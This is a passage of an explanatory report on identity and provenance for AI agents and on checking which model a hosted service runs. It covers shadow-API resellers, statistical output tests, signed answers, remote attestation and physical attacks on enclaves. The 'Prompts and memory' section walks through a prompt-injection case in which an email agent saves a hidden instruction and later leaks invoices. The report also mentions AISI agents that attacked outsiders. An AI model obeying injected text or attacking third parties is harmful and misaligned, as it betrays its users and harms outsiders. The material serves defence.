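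NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February to develop standards that let different companies' agents work together. Delegation through several agents is unresolved here too. WorkOS, which sells login software, warns that companies that depend on long chains of agents should expect to "pioneer".

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on several of the missing pieces:

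- **DPoP** is a finished specification, RFC 9449.
- **Transaction Tokens**, still in development, would carry the details of a permission through a series of services and agents, and help to ensure that it narrows on the way.
- **AIMS** is a draft on authentication for AI agents. It combines SPIFFE and OAuth, and ties each agent to a human or organisational owner.

AIMS is an individual submission to the IETF's working group on workload identity, so it does not represent an agreed position of the group. In April 2026 the draft's security considerations section still read "TODO Security". The draft treats an agent as another kind of workload. Otsuka and colleagues argue instead that identity systems for agents need a new design, because an agent can behave differently each time it runs and anyone with its files can copy it. Ordinary programs can also be copied, so the unpredictable behaviour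 is the better argument.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already has authorization rules, based on OAuth 2.1, that let a tool server check that an agent has permission to connect. Otsuka and colleagues listed six weaknesses in April, before the protocol's July revision. The most important is that an agent admitted to a server can use every tool on it by default. If the shipping company's email server offers one tool for drafting messages and another for deleting the archive, an agent that only needs to write drafts can also delete the archive. The server's developer must remember to add a separate check for each tool to prevent this.

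Another weakness is that a tool call doesn't reference the consent that justified it. An investigator who found that an agent had deleted an archive would have to piece together several logs to trace the deletion to a user's request. The protocol deliberately leaves identity to other systems, which makes it easier to adopt. The dispute is over whether developers can be relied on to add the missing controls themselves.

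### Tying an identity to a model and its build

SPIRE can check a program's container image digest before it issues an identity, and at this point access control and supply chain security meet directly. The company can decide which digests to register by applying the acceptance rule from the start of this report. Suppose a program is running from an image $f$, published under the name $n$. Then it receives the agent identity $a$ only if:

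$$\text{accept}(f,n) \;\wedge\; (n,a)\in R$$

$R$ is the company's list of which software may act as which agent. For Ana's coding agent, the steps would be:

1. The release pipeline builds the image and signs an attestation that gives its digest, the source repository and the build system.
2. The company verifies the attestation and registers the digest for the name `agents/coder`.
3. SPIRE compares the running image with the registered digest and issues the identity.
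4. The authorization server accepts the identity and issues a token for Ana's task.

If somebody replaces the image with an altered copy, the digest changes and the agent receives no identity. Without an identity it cannot get a token, and without a token it cannot reach the repository. A failed integrity check therefore removes the agent's access automatically, which neither supply chain security nor identity management could do alone. This is the best evidence so far for the claim that the two disciplines have converged, although their teams could still work separately, with one approving digests and the other deciding what each agent may do.

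The image often does not contain the model, because many systems load the weights from separate storage after the program starts. Swapping the weights would then leave the image digest unchanged. The program that loads the model therefore has to verify the signed file list for the weights, and must not start the agent if the weights do not match it. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal that goes further by placing a digest of the model's parameters in the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity.

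That would make routine updates more work, because every fine-tuned version would need a new approval. The extra work is reasonable for an agent that can move money, but excessive for one that summarises meetings. The method also requires access to the weights. A company that calls a hosted model has no file to hash, so it has to trust the provider or find other proof of which model is answering.

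Binding an identity to a release's digest would not have caught the October attack on LiteLLM. A company that registered the malicious release's digest after checking its signature would have given the malware an identity along with the gateway. A company therefore needs good reason to trust an attestation before tying permissions to it.

### Prompts and memory

Even a correct digest of the right model doesn't cover an agent's instructions, the documents it reads or what it has saved in memory, all of which help determine its behaviour. Suppose the shipping company has a second agent that answers customers' email. On Monday, a stranger sends it a message with a hidden instruction to copy future invoices to an outside address, and the agent saves the instruction to memory. On Thursday, it begins sending the copies. Its image, weights and SPIFFE name haven't changed since the week before, and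 its token is valid.

The company can add a digest of the system prompt, the fixed instructions its staff wrote, because these change only when somebody edits them. It can also hash the agent's memory and each incoming message, but nobody can approve those digests in advance because the contents do not exist yet. Those hashes give investigators a record but do not prevent an attack.

Kainan and Hershman propose a way to keep such records for code written by agents. When an agent changes code, the software around the agent would sign a statement linking the change to the logs of every session behind it. The statement would identify the model, the tools and the person responsible, and could list the documents the agent had been given and anyone who reviewed the work. The logs can record both the model the software requested and, if known, the one it received. A gate could then refuse any change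 without a complete record. If somebody later discovered a malicious web page, the company could search for the sessions in which an agent had read it. The logs would have to be stored where the agent could not edit them. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but do not report a working system.

However, Otsuka and colleagues write that provenance shows where an agent came from and how it was built, but not why it acts as it does. In the July incidents, AISI knew which model it was running and had set the task itself, yet some of the agents attacked outsiders. An accurate provenance record for Mythos 5 would not have predicted the attacks.

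This is the first of five gaps that Otsuka and colleagues find in current technology and law:

- **Intent.** No credential can show whether an agent is pursuing its user's goal or an attacker's.
- **Delegation.** Nobody can reliably trace responsibility through a long chain of agents.
- **Integrity of the identity.** An attacker can hijack an agent or run many copies of it while its credentials remain valid.
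- **Oversight.** Organisations set rules for agents that they do not monitor. In the Gravitee survey, they actively monitored or secured an average of 47.1% of their agents.
- **Cost.** The checks use computing power, and one analysis found 144 non-human identities for every human one in large organisations.

On oversight, they also argue that strict rules can backfire. If a company blocks every agent without an approved identity, employees may run their agents somewhere the company cannot see. This is plausible, but they do not measure how often it happens. An easy way to register agents would make employees less tempted to hide them.

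Otsuka and colleagues conclude that more engineering alone will not close the gaps. That seems right for intent at present, but a company can limit the harm an agent can do without knowing its intentions. SpruceID recommends expecting prompt injection and using tight permissions to contain it. The email agent could not have leaked the invoices if it had been allowed to reply only to the customer who wrote in.

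Permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission", as another reader of NIST's August post put it. An agent that may give refunds of up to €50 can repeatedly give them to the wrong people. A company can add rules that check each action in context, such as a limit of one refund per order. Otsuka and colleagues describe several systems that apply such rules before an action runs. A hijacked agent can still do whatever harm the rules allow, so the most valuable permissions need either very specific rules or a person's approval.

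### What practitioners reported

Rahman and colleagues report that workload identity was the central theme of the session on build systems at the September 2025 industry meeting where participants also suggested "capability-change diffs". Participants said they could not trust an artifact's provenance without knowing which workload had run the build. They complained that the login protocol pipelines use behaved inconsistently, and wanted registries to verify a publisher's identity before accepting an upload.

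These practitioners secure software builds, and they concluded that identity was the missing piece of their own work. That supports the convergence claim, but there were only ten of them, from eight organisations, and the organisers kept their names and employers secret. The October attack on LiteLLM a year later showed that verifying the workload is not enough by itself.

The participants wanted to extend the same approach to AI by giving agents their own identities and issuing an attestation for each step of a model's training. They were wary of connecting agents to internal systems through MCP. Some of their organisations blocked these connections by default or tightly limited them, because a tool that can fetch code from internal repositories and documents adds suppliers to a product without anybody recording them.

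Panellists also suggested letting only experienced developers use agents for high-impact work such as changing code, while junior engineers would get read-only agents. This makes sense if the main danger is that a beginner will accept bad code. It offers less protection against a stolen token, because the most senior people tend to have the most access, as the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation did.

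## Checking which model a remote service runs

Customers of a hosted model have no files to check against a digest or a signature. The provider may save money by answering requests with a cheaper model than the one on its price list, since customers have trouble telling the difference.

### Resellers that name one model and run another

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. They searched the code published with research papers and found 17 of these services, used in 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

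The researchers tested eight models on each of three popular resellers. This gave them 24 endpoints, each an address at which a service offers one model. A fingerprinting program, LLMmap, sent each endpoint a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model.

Those 11 failures vary in seriousness. Four endpoints matched another company's model, including two resellers' "GPT-5" endpoints that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. One of those resellers charged OpenAI's full price. Three DeepSeek endpoints matched a different DeepSeek model, which in two cases lacked step-by-step reasoning. The remaining four matched a larger or newer model from the right company. A cheating reseller would usually have little reason to supply one, so some of these may be fingerprinting errors.

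To measure such errors, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own, three that served the advertised model and three that substituted another. LLMmap wrongly flagged the unsubstituted endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. At a 3% error rate, 24 unsubstituted endpoints would produce less than one false positive on average, so chance alone does not explain 11 positives. But the unsubstituted endpoints covered only three models, and the audit provides no evidence about the other 14 resellers.

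A correct fingerprint did not guarantee good service either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from about 84% on Google's own service to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the right model but cut its reasoning short to save money.

### Comparing outputs statistically

Fingerprinting finds the closest known model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of something simpler, which is whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model with the same settings. Suppose the shipping company buys access to an open model and can also run a trusted copy. It would do the following:

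1. It picks 25 prompts and collects 10 answers to each from the trusted copy and 10 from the service. The answers vary because models choose words partly at random.
2. It lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and measures how often they have the same word fragment in the same position.
3. It averages this similarity within the trusted copy's answers ($s_{AA}$), within the service's answers ($s_{BB}$) and between the two groups ($s_{AB}$), then computes

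$$D = s_{AA} + s_{BB} - 2s_{AB}$$

4. It mixes all the answers together, deals them at random into two new groups and recomputes $D$, many times over. If the real $D$ is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, it flags the service.

If the service runs the same model, the three averages should be about equal and $D$ should be close to zero. If answers agree at 30% of positions within each group but at only 22% between groups, $D$ is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.22, or 0.16.

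The last step limits false alarms to about 5%. In simulations with 10 answers per prompt, the median chance of detecting a change, such as heavy compression of the weights or a hidden watermark, was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which is common and usually does little harm. It is also less likely to detect a change when a service returns plain text, because the tester then has to compare characters instead of word fragments.

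In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied a stricter version of the test, with a 1% false-alarm limit, to 31 endpoints offering Meta's Llama models. It flagged 11, including some at Amazon and all of Perplexity's. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Compression or a wrongly implemented setting could have caused a flag, so it did not prove that a company had swapped the model. But some of the differences were as large as those between different models.

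When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on their six endpoints, it wrongly flagged honest ones 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of the substitutions. A company that tested an honest service every month with a 5% false-alarm rate would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should repeat any test that flags a service before accusing the provider.

Newer tests are far cheaper. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick an item from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some items more often than others, and the favoured items differ from one model to another. An audit used five such questions and 250 requests, and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 once the researchers had stored the genuine model's answers. They report high detection rates across all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models.

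### False accusations and evasion

An honest service can fail these tests because its operator has changed something other than the model. Miao and colleagues found that even minor configuration changes made some unchanged models fail. Providers also add their own instructions to customers' prompts, and *AgentProv* (2026) reports that these instructions cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers. The paper proposes comparing which tools a model calls in given situations, and reports that this detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models it tested.

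A dishonest service can pass the test by recognising it. A reseller that receives the same request to pick a colour 50 times can easily guess that it is being tested and send those requests to the genuine model. Varying the questions and mixing them with ordinary traffic would make the test harder to spot.

The reseller can also substitute the cheap model only some of the time. If it does so for 10% of requests, a tester who sends 200 will get about 20 answers from the substitute, and no single answer will reveal the substitution. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), tests adjusted to tolerate the range of settings that honest providers use had no power to detect this. The paper's own method scores each answer by how surprising it would be coming from the advertised model, so that a few odd answers can stand out. This requires a way to score text with the advertised model, which customers of closed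 models usually lack.

All these tests require a trustworthy source of answers from the genuine model. Anyone with enough hardware can get them from an open model by running the published weights, but the only source for a closed model is the developer's own service. Customers can use that service to check a reseller, but they can check the developer only against its own earlier answers. This may reveal that the model has changed, but not which model the service ran originally.

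### Signing each answer

A developer could sign its model's answers so that a reseller's customers can check where they came from. Ordinary web encryption identifies only the server a customer has reached, not where a reseller's server gets its answers. The developer's signature would still be valid after the reseller passed the answer on, just as a package's signature is still valid when the package is downloaded from a mirror.

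Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a format for such signatures. It works like this:

1. The client adds a field to its request that asks for a signature and contains a random value, so that nobody can pass off an old signature as new.
2. The provider rewrites the request in a standard layout, so that spacing and field order do not matter, and computes its digest. It does the same for the answer.
3. The provider signs the two digests together and attaches the signature to the answer.
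4. The client recomputes both digests from what it sent and received. It then checks the signature with the provider's published key and confirms that it trusts this signer.

Many services send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. AEX links the pieces in a chain:

$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \parallel h_i)$$

Here $H$ is SHA-256, $h_i$ is a digest of piece $i$ and its position, and $\parallel$ joins two values end to end. The chain starts from the digest of the request, and the provider signs the final value. If anyone changes, removes or reorders a piece, the final value no longer matches.

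Suppose the shipping company asks a reseller for a developer's best model. If the reseller answers with a small open model, it cannot produce the developer's signature. If it forwards the request but changes the model's name to that of a cheaper model, the developer signs the altered request, and the digest does not match what the company sent. If it removes the signature, a client that requires one rejects the answer. AEX lets clients leave some fields out of the digest because gateways may have good reasons to change them. The company must make sure the digest includes the model's name.

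Guan does not claim that the signature shows which weights produced an answer or whether the provider added hidden instructions. A developer that quietly switched to a compressed model could still sign its answers. A reseller could also sign with its own key, so the client needs a policy on whose signatures to accept, as it does for software packages.

The signatures would be particularly useful to researchers, who could publish signed answers with a paper so that readers could confirm where the answers came from. But AEX is a prototype that Guan has tested only on a local set-up, and it would help with resellers only if the model developers adopted it. Developers may hesitate because their terms forbid resale and signatures would make resold access more trustworthy. But they also have a reason to adopt it, because fake versions of their models damage their reputations.

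### Remote attestation with Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Remote attestation provides evidence about the software on a server. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that this separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer whose data it processes. The chip can also sign a statement about which software it has loaded.

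Apple uses the technique in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process for servers with Apple's own chips:

1. Apple records digests of all the code in each release in a public transparency log.
2. Before a server goes into use, Apple inspects the hardware and issues a certificate for a key that the chip protects.
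3. When the server starts, the hardware checks and hashes the software it loads. The resulting digests are called the measurement. Only code that Apple has signed can run, and nobody can add more while the server is running.
4. The server presents a signed statement of its measurement, together with a public key for encrypting requests.
5. The user's phone checks the certificate and looks for the measurement in the public log. If both checks succeed, it encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. Otherwise it sends that server nothing.

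The last step resembles a company refusing to install a package. The phone decides before it sends any data, whereas a customer who tests outputs has already sent requests to a service that may be dishonest.

Apple designed the system mainly to protect privacy. To prove which model is answering, the evidence also has to cover the weights, as with agent identities. Apple gives its model files the same integrity protection as its code, and a service that sells named models could include a digest of the weights in the measurement.

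Somebody must also publish which digest belongs to which model. Anyone can compute an open model's digest from the released files, but only the developer can compute a closed model's. Customers of a closed model could therefore check whether it had changed, but would have to trust the developer about which model it was.

### What must be public, and whom the client must trust

If outsiders can't examine the measured software, a matching measurement shows only that the server is running whatever its operator chose to run. Apple therefore publishes its software images for inspection and gives researchers tools to run them. It promises to publish each image within 90 days of logging the release, or sooner if an update replaces it, so a release might handle users' data for weeks before outsiders can study it. Apple publishes only some of the source code, so researchers must work mostly from compiled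 programs.

Everyone also has to see the same log. If Apple could show one user's phone a different log, it could send that user's requests to servers running special software. An append-only public log makes this hard to do unnoticed, provided somebody compares copies of the log.

Published software can still contain flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute that earned its finder $150,000. This type of flaw can let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. A server running the flawed release would still have passed the phone's check.

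The client must also trust the hardware maker, because a signed measurement is only as trustworthy as the key that signed it. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that Apple effectively owns these keys, which limits what attestation can guarantee to users. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and certifies the servers, so a dishonest Apple could certify a server that reported a false measurement. An outside observer monitors the inspection of new servers, and Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over the process for the year to April 2026, according to Apple's *SOC 3* (2026). Both are ordinary checks on a company's conduct, which users cannot repeat on their phones.

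In June 2026 Apple began extending the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions. An append-only ledger lists every Google machine in the service, and for components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two hardware makers, so an attacker would have to defeat both. This spreads trust among more companies, but it also requires users to rely on more companies' chips working as promised.

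Even large companies that make their own chips depend on others for this. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November 2026 that Google's new confidential AI chip relies on AMD processors to host it, although Google makes its own processor.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could break these protections cheaply. The WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5, which current servers use.

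The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but identical data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value until the encryption key changes, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) watched the memory while an Intel processor signed an attestation. The processor filled a table in memory and read values from it moments later. By matching the encrypted values it read to the entries in the table, they worked out a secret number used in the signature, and from that number the signing key. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

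Intel's systems rated the machine as fully up to date. With the machine's key, the researchers could sign false measurements for any computer. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different machine as their own and ran programs with no protection while passing NVIDIA's check. One of the programs was a front end for a language model, so a dishonest AI service could use the same method to fake evidence that it was running a model it had never loaded.

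Intel responded to *TEE.fail* (2025) by saying that its technology is still not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD took the same position. SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue a fix. Intel also told the researchers that a software update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and trusts that company's physical security. It is much less help to the customer of an unknown reseller. This customer most needs to check the reseller, but attestation is weakest against the reseller because it may own the servers and be able to open them.

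The problem remained in late 2026. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for better hardware is unrealistic, since Intel's earlier design for personal computers resisted such attacks but was discontinued, partly because it was slow. Some attacks do not require opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. Vendors can sometimes repair flaws in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Google Cloud's *Release notes* record a vulnerability in Intel's confidential computing firmware in February 2026 and another affecting AMD's version in April, which Google had already addressed when it announced it.

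Defenders have responded to the physical attacks by checking where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues describe services that accept attestations only from processors in known data centres, or only from a list of approved chips. Intel advises customers to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and suggests that owners use certificates to identify the machines they control. Apple's hardware ledger should offer similar protection, because a forged attestation from a privately owned machine would not match an entry.

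Remote attestation began as a way to avoid trusting whoever runs the server. With location checks, the customer again has to know who the operator is and whether it keeps intruders away from the hardware. Proof of what software is running therefore depends partly on the operator's identity, which supports the convergence claim. But the customer still has to trust the operator with less than without attestation. If a cloud company keeps its server rooms locked, it cannot change the measured software unnoticed, even if its administrators control everything outside the protected area.

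### Comparing the methods

Cryptographers have also worked on ways to prove, without trusted hardware, that a particular model computed a particular answer. In 2024, Gao and colleagues considered these proofs too slow for large language models, citing a 2022 experiment in which one proof took 41 minutes for a single prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters.

| Method | What it shows | Who can check it | Main cost |
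|---|---|---|---|
| Output tests | Whether the answers detectably differ from those of the genuine model | Anyone with a trusted source of genuine answers | From under a cent to about a dollar per audit, repeated regularly |
| AEX | A particular provider signed this answer to this request | Anyone who has both and trusts the provider | The provider has to adopt it |
| Remote attestation | The server loaded software, and possibly weights, with a known digest | The client, before sending anything | Special chips, published software and secure buildings |
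| Cryptographic proof | A particular model computed this answer | Anyone with the proof | Very heavy computation |

Customers can already test a service's outputs without its cooperation, so output testing is the only practical check on most resellers. The other methods need the provider's cooperation, which a provider that intends to cheat will not volunteer. They are more useful to honest providers that want to prove which model they run, and to large customers that can demand proof in a contract.

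Zhang and colleagues recommend that customers buy directly from the developer if they can, which removes the reseller. Customers who also want evidence about the developer could combine attestation with AEX signatures, since Guan notes that a trusted execution environment can itself issue the signatures. Attestation would show which software, and ideally which weights, the server had loaded, and the signature would connect them to a particular answer. A customer could keep that record and show it to an auditor later, although an operator who had extracted the chip's key could forge both the attestation and the signature.
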